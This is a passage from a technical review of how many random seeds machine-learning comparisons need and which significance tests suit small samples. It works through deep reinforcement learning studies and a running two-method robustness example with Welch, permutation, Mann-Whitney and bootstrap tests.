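Researchers usually estimate σ from a small pilot experiment, but a few runs give a very imprecise estimate. If the scores are normally distributed and s is the standard deviation of k pilot runs, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, the middle 95% of that distribution extends from 0.48 to 11.1, which gives a 95% confidence interval for σ of 0.6 to 2.9 times s. The required number of runs depends on σ², so its range is even wider.

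| Pilot runs | True σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs needed, as a multiple of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.2 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 8 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.1 |

If the σ of 4 points in the earlier example came from five pilot runs, the comparison could need anywhere from 11 to about 230 runs per method instead of the planned 29. In the running example, A's standard deviation of 5.4 points is compatible with a true σ of 3.2 to 15.5 points. Pooling the two methods' pilot runs narrows the range if both methods have the same σ. With five runs of each, the required number could still be 0.5 to 3.7 times the estimate.

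*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, reports a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03, based on run-to-run variance estimated from two control seeds. The true run-to-run σ could be many times larger than that estimate (see the first row of the table), so the 0.03 is a very rough guide.

A pilot underestimates σ more often than it overestimates it, so errors in the estimate don't cancel out. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example where a one-sided test needs 17 runs to detect an effect of 0.9. If a five-run pilot underestimated σ by 40%, the same calculation would give seven runs. If scores are normally distributed, about one five-run pilot in six underestimates σ by at least that much. Colas and colleagues recommend using 20 pilot runs and making the final experiment larger than the calculated size.

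Twenty pilot runs may take more compute than the experiment they are meant to plan. Knopov and Shvai tested a remedy that needs fewer pilot runs, which replaces the pilot variance estimate in the formula with an upper confidence bound on the variance. With five pilot runs of each method, the 80% upper bound is 1.74 times the pooled variance. In the example with σ = 4, this raises the requirement from 29 runs per method to 50.

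They tried both rules on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. They drew a pilot of five runs per method, calculated how many runs the main experiment needed for 80% power, and then drew fresh runs for it. The main experiment tested whether two methods are equivalent, which uses a different run-count formula but the same estimate of variance. Using the pilot variance directly gave a power of only 60% to 66%, and two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Using the upper bound raised the power to between 78% and 80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs as the simpler rule and about twice as many as a design based on the true variance.

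The upper bound came close to the target partly by luck. It assumes normal scores, but this collection has a long tail of bad runs, and the bound exceeded the true variance in only 61% of pilots instead of the intended 80%. About 60% of ten-run pilots contained none of the worst 5% of seeds. When Knopov and Shvai repeated the simulation with normal scores, the bound gave a power of 88% to 89%, above the target. If a few runs fail badly on a robustness measure, no formula can account for failures that the pilot didn't contain.

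Knopov and Shvai also leave the pilot runs out of the final test. Reusing them would make the number of runs depend on the data being tested, which can change the false positive rate, just as stopping an experiment early can.

### Why the pilot shouldn't supply the difference

A pilot also produces an observed difference, which Colas and colleagues use as Δ in their worked example. Five runs each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that a one-sided test needed ten runs of each algorithm to detect the observed difference of 1,382, and with that many runs they found a clear difference (p = 0.0037).

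The plan worked, but it relied on an imprecise estimate. The observed difference of 1,382 had a standard error of about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, which would have required four times as many runs. Even with the observed difference, a two-sided test would have needed 13 runs of each algorithm.

Krishnamachari's version of the procedure avoids this by taking only the standard deviation from the pilot. The researcher sets Δ to the smallest improvement they would care about, which doesn't depend on the pilot's results. In a robustness study, Δ might be the smallest gain that would justify a method's extra training compute.

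### Low power exaggerates the effects that pass

When an underpowered experiment detects a real difference, the estimated difference tends to be too large, because estimates close to the true value don't reach significance. Suppose the true difference is 0.5σ and each method has five runs. The standard error is 0.63σ and the t cut-off is 2.31, so when the sample standard deviations are close to σ, the observed difference must be at least about 1.46σ to be significant, nearly three times the true value.

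In the simulations by Colas and colleagues, this happened about 11% of the time. The estimated difference, averaged over all significant results, is about three times the true one, and roughly one significant result in 30 favours the wrong method. With σ = 4, a real gain of two points would typically be published as a gain of about six.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) named these two errors in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error, is the factor by which an estimate might overstate the effect. A type S (sign) error is an estimate in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating both when designing a study, and say the hardest part is finding a plausible effect size from outside information.

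The exaggeration arises when researchers publish only significant gains, because that leaves out the underestimates that would otherwise balance the overestimates. The problem shrinks as power grows. With five runs, a true difference of σ must still be measured at about 1.5σ to reach significance, but a true difference of 2σ can reach it without being overestimated.

When an experiment has few runs, noise can carry a small effect past the significance threshold. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* therefore describes it as a fallacy to treat a significant result as especially impressive because the experiment was small. This common reaction to low power makes matters worse, since it leads people to assume the effect must be strong.

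The other is to tighten the threshold without adding runs. Colas and colleagues recommend a 1% significance level when in doubt, which reduces false positives. But *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out that stricter thresholds increase the overestimation of the effects that still pass. In the five-run example, the 1% level raises the difference required for significance from 1.46σ to 2.12σ, more than four times the true value.

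Exaggerated effects also lead researchers to plan too few runs in later studies. Someone who wants to replicate a reported gain of 1.46σ will calculate that nine runs of each method are enough. If the true gain is 0.5σ, nine runs have a power of about 17%, and 64 runs of each are needed. The replication will probably fail even though the method is better.

### Power computed from the observed difference

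After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate power from the observed difference, find that it is low, and argue that the experiment was too small to detect a real effect. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) calls this use of power "fundamentally flawed".

As the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains, the p-value completely determines observed power, which is the power to detect a true difference equal to the observed one. Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error. Observed power is then about Φ(z − 1.96), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 means z = 1.96 and a power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.20 means a power of 25%. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed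 power below 50%.

The pilot by Colas and colleagues had a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which corresponds to 0.05 in a one-sided test. They calculated a 51% chance that a one-sided test would miss a true difference as large as the observed one. This calculation added no information beyond the p-value, because any result exactly at the significance threshold gives about 50%.

Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts this for a single test, such as one comparison of two training methods, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey against every power calculation that uses observed effects.

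A power calculation after the experiment is still useful if Δ is chosen independently of the observed difference. If the observed standard deviations in the running example were the true ones, five runs of each method would give 80% power only for differences of about nine points or more. A reader who cares about a three-point gain in robustness can conclude that this experiment was too small to rule one out, regardless of the observed difference.

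## What did deep reinforcement learning researchers learn from counting seeds?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the agent's actions. These actions affect which situations the agent meets next, and so the data it learns from, which means a small random difference early in training can change the rest of the run. As a result, seed noise is often large. Since at least 2017, researchers have studied how many seeds a comparison needs.

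The studies from 2017 to 2023 used older algorithms on video games and simulated robots, and their values of σ don't apply to current systems. But the problems they showed with comparisons based on few runs aren't specific to those algorithms.

### Two early demonstrations

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran the TRPO algorithm ten times, varying only the seed, on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group, which plot the score against training time. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

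The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. Henderson and colleagues describe the test as an average t-test over the whole of training, so it uses many points from the same ten curves. Points from the same run aren't independent, because a run that is ahead at one moment is usually still ahead shortly afterwards, so ten runs provide only ten independent observations. The reported t-statistic and p-value also don't match an ordinary t-test on ten scores, where t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

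A valid test would first reduce each run to one score, such as its final score. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and at the 5% level about six of those splits would show a significant difference by chance.

The example shows that two averages of five runs can differ widely even when the method is the same. Few papers at the time used more than five runs. Of seven that Henderson and colleagues list, four used three to five runs, one used three to nine, and two reported only their best few runs. Their own tests on final scores show that five runs can be too few to establish a difference between algorithms. On a walking task, an algorithm called ACKTR averaged 2,285 and another called DDPG averaged 1,582, but the p-value was 0.33.

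They also found that TRPO, with the same settings, averaged 3,576 on HalfCheetah in one software library and 1,046 in another. Running more seeds would not remove this difference because it comes from the code, which is therefore part of the method being compared.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between two sets of five runs of the same DDPG implementation on HalfCheetah. They scored each run by its average over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's test, a t-test that allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. They also calculated a bootstrap interval for the difference by resampling the observed scores many times with replacement. It ran from 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero.

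One false positive proves little, because a correct test at the 5% level produces one in about 20 comparisons of a method with itself. Colas and colleagues therefore measured the false positive rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and testing for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap detected a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5% of the time. These rates are approximate because they come from the same 42 runs, whose scores seemed to form two clusters.

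The two tests also gave different results for the five-run pilot experiment, which compared two DDPG variants. Welch's test found no significant difference, but the bootstrap interval ran from 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero. The later ten-run experiment suggests that there was a real difference, but an interval that is too narrow will exclude zero too often when there is none. Colas and colleagues recommended using Welch's test instead of the bootstrap, and never using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

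### Pooling runs over many games

Twenty runs per method take a lot of computing time when a benchmark contains dozens of games, because each game needs its own runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that even five runs on each of 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They looked for ways to draw reliable conclusions from a few runs per game by analysing all the games together.

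For their main case study, they ran several published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. With extra runs of one algorithm, this came to 18,200 runs. They then drew small subsets to see what a paper might have reported with three, five or ten runs per game.

Researchers usually rescaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and an average human scored 1, averaged the runs for each game and reported the median game. This median varied so much between subsets of runs that it took 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate it well. It was also biased, and for an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. An algorithm could also score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The mean, on the other hand, can be dominated by a few games with enormous scores.

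Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores from all runs of all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it drops 65 of the 260 scores at each end and averages the middle 130. The result varies less than the median, and one extreme game can't dominate it.

Robustness researchers who want to know how badly a method can fail need to keep its lowest scores, which an interquartile mean discards. In the running example, it drops the lowest and highest of each method's five scores, giving 67.3 for A and 60 for B. A's lead grows from 6 points to 7.3 because the calculation ignores the run that scored 57.

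Agarwal and colleagues used a stratified bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of the interquartile mean. If there are five runs per game, the procedure draws five scores with replacement from each game's runs and calculates the interquartile mean of all the drawn scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Every game contributes the same number of scores to each resample, so no resample can contain too many easy games.

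Pooling across games makes the bootstrap usable with fewer runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues checked how often the intervals contained the value calculated from 200 runs. For many single games, they did so less than 95% of the time even with 30 runs, but pooled intervals came close to 95% with five to ten runs per game. With three runs, even the pooled intervals were too narrow. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also states that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

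The pooled interval reflects how much results would vary across new runs on the same games. The intervals became much wider when Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to represent a different choice of games.

Their reanalysis reversed or weakened several published rankings:

| Benchmark | Published claim | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, short training | OTR scores higher than DER | DER may be better |
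| 26 Atari games, short training | CURL scores higher than DER | DER is better when both use the same scoring rule |
| 55 Atari games, long training | M-IQN beats Rainbow | The intervals overlap |
| 55 Atari games, long training | C51 is much better than DQN | The intervals overlap when DQN uses a different optimizer |
| Six simulated control tasks | Each new algorithm beats some earlier ones | Most don't consistently rank above those they claimed to beat |
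| Procgen, 16 games that test generalization | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | The probability of improvement is 40% to 50% |

Seed noise doesn't explain all of these changes. CURL's published score, unlike DER's, was the best of ten evaluations during training. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two algorithms, because the algorithms' separate intervals can overlap even when one is better. They found that SPR's lead over DER was unclear with 5 to 15 runs but clear with more.

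The probability of improvement is the chance that one run of the new algorithm beats one run of the old one on a randomly chosen game. In the running example it is 80%, because A wins 20 of the 25 pairings. It is easy to misread as the chance that the new algorithm is better on average.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, for a number of published improvements, the probability that a run of the new method outscores a run of the old one was only 50% to 70%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, 70% corresponds to a standardized effect of 0.74. Gains in this range can therefore be real, but detecting even the largest of them on a single task would take about 30 runs of each method.

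### Adding runs in stages

Two methods that perform similarly take more runs to tell apart than two that differ widely, so any fixed number of runs will be too many for some comparisons and too few for others. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that adds runs in stages and stops once the difference is clear. It also reported that most researchers still used five runs or fewer. At a major machine learning conference in 2022, 18 papers used the family of simulated robots that includes HalfCheetah. Eleven of them used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten.

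If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each batch of runs and stops at the first significant result, the overall false positive rate rises above 5%, because each batch adds another chance of a false positive. With five equal batches and normally distributed scores, the rate is about 14%. AdaStop avoids this increase by dividing the permitted 5% among the batches. When researchers compare several algorithms, it also keeps the chance of any false positive across all comparisons at or below 5%.

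Each stage uses a permutation test. If two methods had the same distribution of scores, the labels A and B would be arbitrary. The test therefore reassigns the labels in many ways and checks whether the observed difference between the means is among the largest.

Suppose a researcher compares two methods in up to six stages, with five runs of each method per stage. The first stage may use a sixth of the permitted 5%, or 0.83%. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and 0.83% of 126 is just over one, so only the most extreme division counts as significant. AdaStop can therefore stop after the first stage only if all five runs of one method score higher than all five runs of the other. The running example fails this condition because A's 57 is below all of B's scores, so AdaStop would require five more runs of each method.

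Mathieu and colleagues measured how many runs AdaStop saves, using stored HalfCheetah scores from two algorithms, SAC and TD3. Colas and colleagues had found in 2019 that standard tests needed 15 runs of each algorithm for 80% power. With a limit of 20 runs of each, AdaStop reached 82% power using an average of 12. But Mathieu and colleagues advise a limit of at least 30. With a limit of 30, split into six stages of five runs, AdaStop averaged 14.5 runs and reached 88% power. In this example, AdaStop either needed about a fifth fewer runs than the standard tests or gave somewhat more power with about the same number.

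AdaStop saves more runs when the differences between algorithms are large. Mathieu and colleagues compared SAC with three other algorithms on HalfCheetah, and AdaStop needed only five runs to separate SAC from all three. It used all 30 runs for the pairs it couldn't separate.

AdaStop's exact guarantee covers methods with identical score distributions. If two methods have the same mean but different distributions, the guarantee holds only approximately, and only with enough runs. In simulations with at most 25 runs and equal means, the false positive rate rose to almost 10% when one algorithm's scores formed two equal clusters, and to 20% when one in ten runs scored much higher than the rest. Occasional very low scores, which A may have, would cause the same problem because the test treats both directions alike. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time.

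### Separating the sources of noise

Faster simulators have since made it quicker to run additional seeds. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning on which agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable ones. They chose ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that.

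For a given standard deviation, the width of a confidence interval based on the t distribution falls by a factor of seven between two and five runs, but only by a factor of 1.7 between five and ten. This narrowing is the same whatever difference the researcher wants to detect, so it can't replace a power calculation.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca measured how much of the noise came from the training seed, the test maps and chance during evaluation. The agent has to find a red ball on a small grid within 32 steps while seeing only part of the grid. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory, using the same 30 seeds for each, and retested every trained agent three times. The agents with memory succeeded in 84.0% of tests and those without in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5).

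Detecting a ten-point gap in final success would take 11 seeds, compared with the 93 mentioned earlier for the share of runs that learned the task. A run counted as having learned the task if its success rate was at least 75% in two consecutive checks. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated the checks on the same saved agents, the classification changed for 8 of the 30 runs with memory.

Chance during evaluation accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict, but only 25% of the variance in the final gap. Evaluating each run three times would therefore reduce the seeds needed from 93 to 46 for the verdict, but only from 11 to 9 for the gap. A robustness study that counts the runs that pass a threshold would have the same problem if many scores were close to the threshold.

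Using the same seeds for both kinds of agent had almost no effect on precision. The standard deviations were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so an unpaired analysis would give an interval of about ±4.3 points around the gap, nearly the same as the paired interval. The shared seed gave both agents the same order of training maps, but networks of different sizes can't start from identical weights.

Pairing worked much better in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), which compared government policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, pairing made the interval for economic output ten times narrower. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the simulation settled into, and that adding a basic income rarely changed the regime.

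This fits the earlier suggestion that pairing helps mainly when the two methods share something substantial. When their scores are uncorrelated, pairing slightly reduces power. With five pairs, a paired t-test has half the degrees of freedom of an unpaired test, which raises the cut-off from 2.31 to 2.78.

All of Reveron-Fonseca's seed counts apply to a fixed set of 64 test maps. A claim about new maps must also allow for the possibility that these 64 were unusually easy or hard. For the agent without memory, this uncertainty is about 7.4 points in either direction, even with unlimited seeds, and reducing it to five points would take about 140 maps. Estimating the gap between the agents to within five points would take 21 seeds on the fixed maps but 178 for maps in general. Similarly, a study that tests on images from three new hospitals can't establish much about hospitals in general, however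 many seeds it uses.

Running more seeds also couldn't explain why the agent with memory scored higher than the one without. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network the number of steps elapsed as an input, the network came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory on new maps. Most of the apparent benefit of memory was the ability to keep track of time.

### What carries over to robustness comparisons

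The check by Colas and colleagues works for any training method. A researcher with a few dozen baseline runs can repeatedly split them into two groups and see how often the planned test finds a difference. AdaStop doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either.

The recommended numbers of seeds don't apply outside deep reinforcement learning, because σ can be very different. In the pilot by Colas and colleagues, the standard deviation of one DDPG variant was 38% of its mean. σ was about 0.1% of the mean for ordinary ImageNet accuracy but 43% on the HANS sentences where a shortcut fails, so some robustness scores are as noisy as those in deep reinforcement learning.

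Reinforcement learning is not always much noisier than supervised learning. *SD-Search* (2026) reports results for language models that learn to use a search engine, each trained with five seeds. On the larger test sets, the standard deviations were 0.6 to 1.5 points, and the supervised method varied only slightly less than the two that used reinforcement learning. On a set of 125 questions, the standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.8 points, but by Jordan's formula, test-set noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points.

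The shape of the score distribution also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER 100 times per game, most games had scores that were skewed, heavy-tailed or multi-peaked. Coakley and Gundersen's image classification scores were mostly closer to normal, but the small-sample problems seen in deep reinforcement learning are more likely to recur on tests such as HANS, where runs may fall into distinct groups.

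Pooling scores over tasks needs the most care. In the Atari experiments, each score came from a separate training run, so five runs on each of 26 games gave 130 independent scores. In a robustness study, researchers usually train a model once and test it on every type of shift. Testing five models on 15 types of image corruption gives 75 scores, but those scores come from only five independent training runs.

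A stratified bootstrap that resampled each corruption separately would treat all 75 scores as independent. If a run's scores on different corruptions had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the mean would be almost three times too narrow. The error would be smaller for shifts whose scores are nearly uncorrelated across seeds, as they were for most of Jordan's image sets. Resampling whole runs, with each run's 15 scores kept together, preserves any correlation but leaves the bootstrap with only five runs to draw from.

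## Which tests of the mean can be trusted with a handful of runs?

With five runs of each method, the result can depend on the choice of test. In the running example, five common tests give conflicting answers about whether A scores higher than B.

| Test | p-value | 95% interval for A's lead | Difference at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled t-test | 0.044 | 0.2 to 11.8 | Yes |
| Welch's test | 0.066 | −0.6 to 12.6 | No |
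| Exact permutation test | 0.056 | | No |
| Mann-Whitney test | 0.15 | | No |
| Percentile bootstrap | | 1.2 to 9.8 | Yes |

The two tests that find a difference are also the two whose assumptions fit these data worst.

### Welch's test

Both t-tests divide the observed difference by its standard error. If s is a method's sample standard deviation and n its number of runs, the statistic is

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

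In the running example, A contributes 29/5 = 5.8 to the sum under the root and B contributes 2.5/5 = 0.5. The standard error is √6.3 = 2.51, and t = 6/2.51 = 2.39.

The tests differ in how large t has to be. The pooled t-test assumes that both methods have the same σ, so all ten runs help to estimate it. That gives 8 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 2.31. Welch's test lets each method have its own σ and approximates the degrees of freedom by

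ν ≈ (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

Here ν = 6.3² / (5.8²/4 + 0.5²/4) = 39.69/8.47 = 4.7, which raises the cut-off to 2.62. With five runs of each method, ν ranges from 4, when all the noise comes from one method, to 8, when both are equally noisy. It is near the bottom of that range here because 92% of the noise comes from A.

Both tests give t = 2.39 because the methods have equal numbers of runs, and this value lies between the two cut-offs. The pooled test uses B's five steady runs to help estimate how much A varies, although they aren't evidence of that. If the true standard deviations were 5.4 and 1.6 and the scores were normal, the pooled test would have a false positive rate of about 7% instead of 5%.

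The 95% interval from Welch's test is 6 ± 2.62 × 2.51, or −0.6 to 12.6 points, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain of 12 points. Much of this uncertainty comes from a single run. If A's 57 had been 63, A's mean would have risen by only 1.2 points, but Welch's p-value would have fallen to 0.003.

Welch's test also assumes roughly normal scores. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, examined how t intervals for a single mean behave when that assumption fails. For n observations, the coverage of a 95% interval (how often it contains the true mean) is off by about

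(0.058/n) × (0.14κ − 2.12γ²),

where γ is the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, and κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. Heavy tails do little harm by themselves, but skewness makes the interval miss too often. In Owen's simulations with ten draws from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the t interval contained the true mean 90.0% of the time.

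Skewness matters less in a comparison of two methods, because it largely cancels in the difference if both have similar distributions and equal numbers of runs. The risk is greater when a new method occasionally fails badly and its baseline doesn't, as may be the case with A.

Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* why an accurate interval should extend further toward the long tail. A low outlier is therefore a reason to extend the interval for A's mean downward, rather than to raise the estimate. A sample that happens to contain too few bad runs has too high a mean and too small a standard deviation, so an interval of the usual length will tend to miss the true mean.

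### The permutation test

A permutation test, which AdaStop also uses, compares the observed difference between the means with the differences under other ways of assigning the scores to the methods, so it doesn't assume normally distributed scores. The exact version tries every assignment and counts how many give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

The ten scores can form two groups of five in 126 ways. They total 630, and A's total 330, so a division is at least as extreme as the observed one if either group totals 330 or more. Six divisions combine the four highest scores (66, 67, 69 and 71) with one of the other six. A seventh groups 61, 62, 67, 69 and 71, which also total exactly 330. The p-value is therefore 7/126 = 0.056.

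With so few divisions, the p-value moves in steps of 0.008, and a tiny change in one score can move it across the threshold. If B's 61 had been 60.9, the seventh division would have fallen just short of A's total, making the p-value 6/126 = 0.048. The handling of ties can also move it across the threshold. A program that counted only the divisions more extreme than the observed one would give 5/126 = 0.040, which is wrong because a p-value includes results equal to the observed one.

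The number of divisions also limits how small the p-value can be. Six runs, three from each method, can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value in an exact two-sided permutation test is 1/10. The test could not reach the 5% level even if every run of A beat every run of B by 50 points. An exact two-sided rank test has the same limit because it uses the same divisions.

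| Runs per method | Lowest two-sided p-value, unpaired | Lowest two-sided p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The paired column is for tests that flip the sign of each within-pair difference. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns for n pairs, and two are the most extreme, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

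A t-test can reach significance at the 5% level with three runs because it assumes normally distributed results, which lets it use the size of the gap relative to the spread. That assumption is almost impossible to check with three runs.

A permutation test is exact when the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. Hesterberg describes a dispute in which this was the right hypothesis. The telephone company Verizon had to repair faults for its competitors' customers as quickly as for its own, and a regulator tested for differences at the 1% level. In one comparison of 1,664 repairs for Verizon's customers with 23 for a competitor's, the one-sided p-value was 0.0045 from a pooled t-test, 0.030 from Welch's test and 0.017 from a permutation test. Hesterberg considers the permutation result correct and t-tests an approximation from a time when nobody could compute thousands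 of relabellings.

Robustness claims are usually about means. A permutation test's exact guarantee, like AdaStop's, doesn't cover methods with equal means but different spreads. With equal numbers of runs, a permutation test behaves much like the pooled t-test, and in the running example their p-values are close (0.056 and 0.044). Welch's test fits claims about means better because it allows for different spreads.

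### The Mann-Whitney test

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of A with every run of B and counts the pairs in which A scores higher, here 20 of 25. If the two distributions were the same, all 252 ways of assigning five of the ten ranks to A would be equally likely. A scores higher in at least 20 pairs in 19 of these assignments and in at most 5 pairs in another 19, so the two-sided p-value is 38/252 = 0.15.

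With five runs of each method, the Mann-Whitney test reaches the 5% level only if one method wins at least 23 of the 25 pairings. A's 57 loses to all five runs of B, so A can win at most 20, however well its other runs do. The test uses only ranks, so its result doesn't depend on the 57 being only one point below B's worst score or on A's best run being nine points above B's best. These distances do affect the mean, which is why the Mann-Whitney p-value is so much higher than the others.

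The Mann-Whitney test would still give 0.15 if the 57 had been 20, even though A's mean would then be lower than B's. It concerns the chance that a run of A beats a run of B, which is one of the two definitions of "better" that Reimers and Gurevych gave. It is a test of medians, as textbooks often describe it, only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread. A and B clearly differ in spread, so the result is weak evidence about their medians and even weaker evidence about their means.

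### The percentile bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap treats the five observed scores of each method as if they were the whole distribution. It draws five scores with replacement from A's runs and five from B's, calculates the difference between the two means, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. In the running example, the interval is 1.2 to 9.8, which excludes zero.

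The bootstrap interval is only about two thirds as long as the one from Welch's test, though both use the same data. Part of the difference arises because resampling understates the variance. For a single draw from A's five scores, the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by five, 116/5 = 23.2, whereas the usual estimate divides by four and gives 29. In general, resampling n values multiplies the estimated variance of their mean by (n − 1)/n. With five runs, the variance is 20% too small, and the standard error falls from 2.51 to 2.24.

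Hesterberg notes that this factor depends on the size of each group, not on the total number of observations. Ten runs split into two groups of five therefore give the same bias as a single sample of five. Similarly, in a survey of welfare fraud with only two people in each stratum, the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2).

Most of the gap comes from the cut-off. Welch's test multiplies the standard error by 2.62 because a standard deviation estimated from so few runs may be much too small. The percentile bootstrap doesn't allow for this. For a roughly symmetric distribution, the ends of its interval lie about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the observed difference, as if σ were known. Together, the two effects make the bootstrap interval 0.894 × 1.96/2.62 = 0.67 times as long as Welch's.

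Drawing more resamples can't solve this problem, because every resample still comes from the same five runs. About a third of the resamples of A contain no 57. More resamples do make the ends of the interval more stable, which is why Hesterberg recommends at least 10,000.

For two methods with normal scores and equal σ, the combined effect produces false positive rates of about 12% with 5 runs each, 8% with 10, 6.4% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. When nearly all the noise comes from one method, as it does from A, the rate is closer to the rate for a single mean. Hesterberg calculates that with 5 runs, a 95% percentile interval for one mean misses the true mean 7.7% of the time on each side, or about 15% in total.

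Hesterberg calls the bootstrap's reputation for suiting small samples "backward" and finds that the t interval is more accurate than the percentile bootstrap interval up to n = 34, even for exponential data. In a larger comparison cited by Owen, L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues (2023) calculated intervals for 2,400 numerical integration tasks. They counted a method as failing on a task if its intervals contained the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The percentile bootstrap failed on 1,698 tasks and the t interval on 3. The estimates in those tasks were nearly symmetric with heavy tails, which suits the t interval, so the contrast would be smaller for skewed scores.

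The percentile interval has the advantage of partly adjusting for skewed data. In the running example it extends 4.8 points below the observed difference and 3.8 above it, so it is correctly longer on the side of A's low tail. But Hesterberg shows that it captures only about a third of the asymmetry of an accurate interval, and with five runs it is too short on both sides.

A better bootstrap, the bootstrap t, recalculates the t statistic in each resample and uses the spread of those values to set the cut-offs. In Owen's simulations with ten exponential draws, it covered the mean 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the t interval, but its intervals were 1.4 times as long. With only three paired differences, its interval can be infinite, because many resamples consist of the same value three times, which makes their standard deviation zero and their t statistic infinite. Owen proposes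 a version that gives every observation a random positive weight, which had 93.1% coverage with shorter intervals. The better-known bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap covered the mean only 87.7% of the time, and Owen advises against it for the mean of a small sample.

Recent textbooks still recommend the bootstrap in general terms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrap intervals "often more robust" than a normal approximation, especially for scores combined across tasks. That advice is reasonable for a stratified bootstrap over dozens of separately trained tasks, but not for five runs on one benchmark. Resampling the test items along with the runs, as Knopov and Shvai do, does not increase the number of runs.

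### The simulations by Colas and colleagues

In 2019, Colas and colleagues compared six tests by simulation: the pooled t-test, Welch's test, the Mann-Whitney test, a t-test on ranks, the percentile bootstrap and a permutation test. They drew scores from a normal distribution, a lognormal distribution with a long upper tail, and a bimodal distribution with two equal clusters. They also ran two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on the HalfCheetah running task and drew samples from the resulting scores.

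To measure false positives, they gave both distributions the same centre (the median for the two rank tests, the mean for the others) and counted how often each test gave a significant result at the 5% level. They repeated this for many sample sizes, with equal standard deviations and with one twice the other.

| Distributions | What happened to the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Same shape, same spread | Bootstrap far too high unless there were more than 40 runs; permutation and ranked t-test too high below 5 runs |
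| Two normal distributions, one twice as wide | Little changed |
| Two bimodal distributions, one twice as wide | Both rank tests above 10% at every sample size |
| Two lognormal distributions, one twice as wide | Rank tests at or below 5% with more than 10 runs; other tests about 7%, even with 50 |
| Lognormal against a symmetric distribution | Rank tests very high, and worse with more runs |
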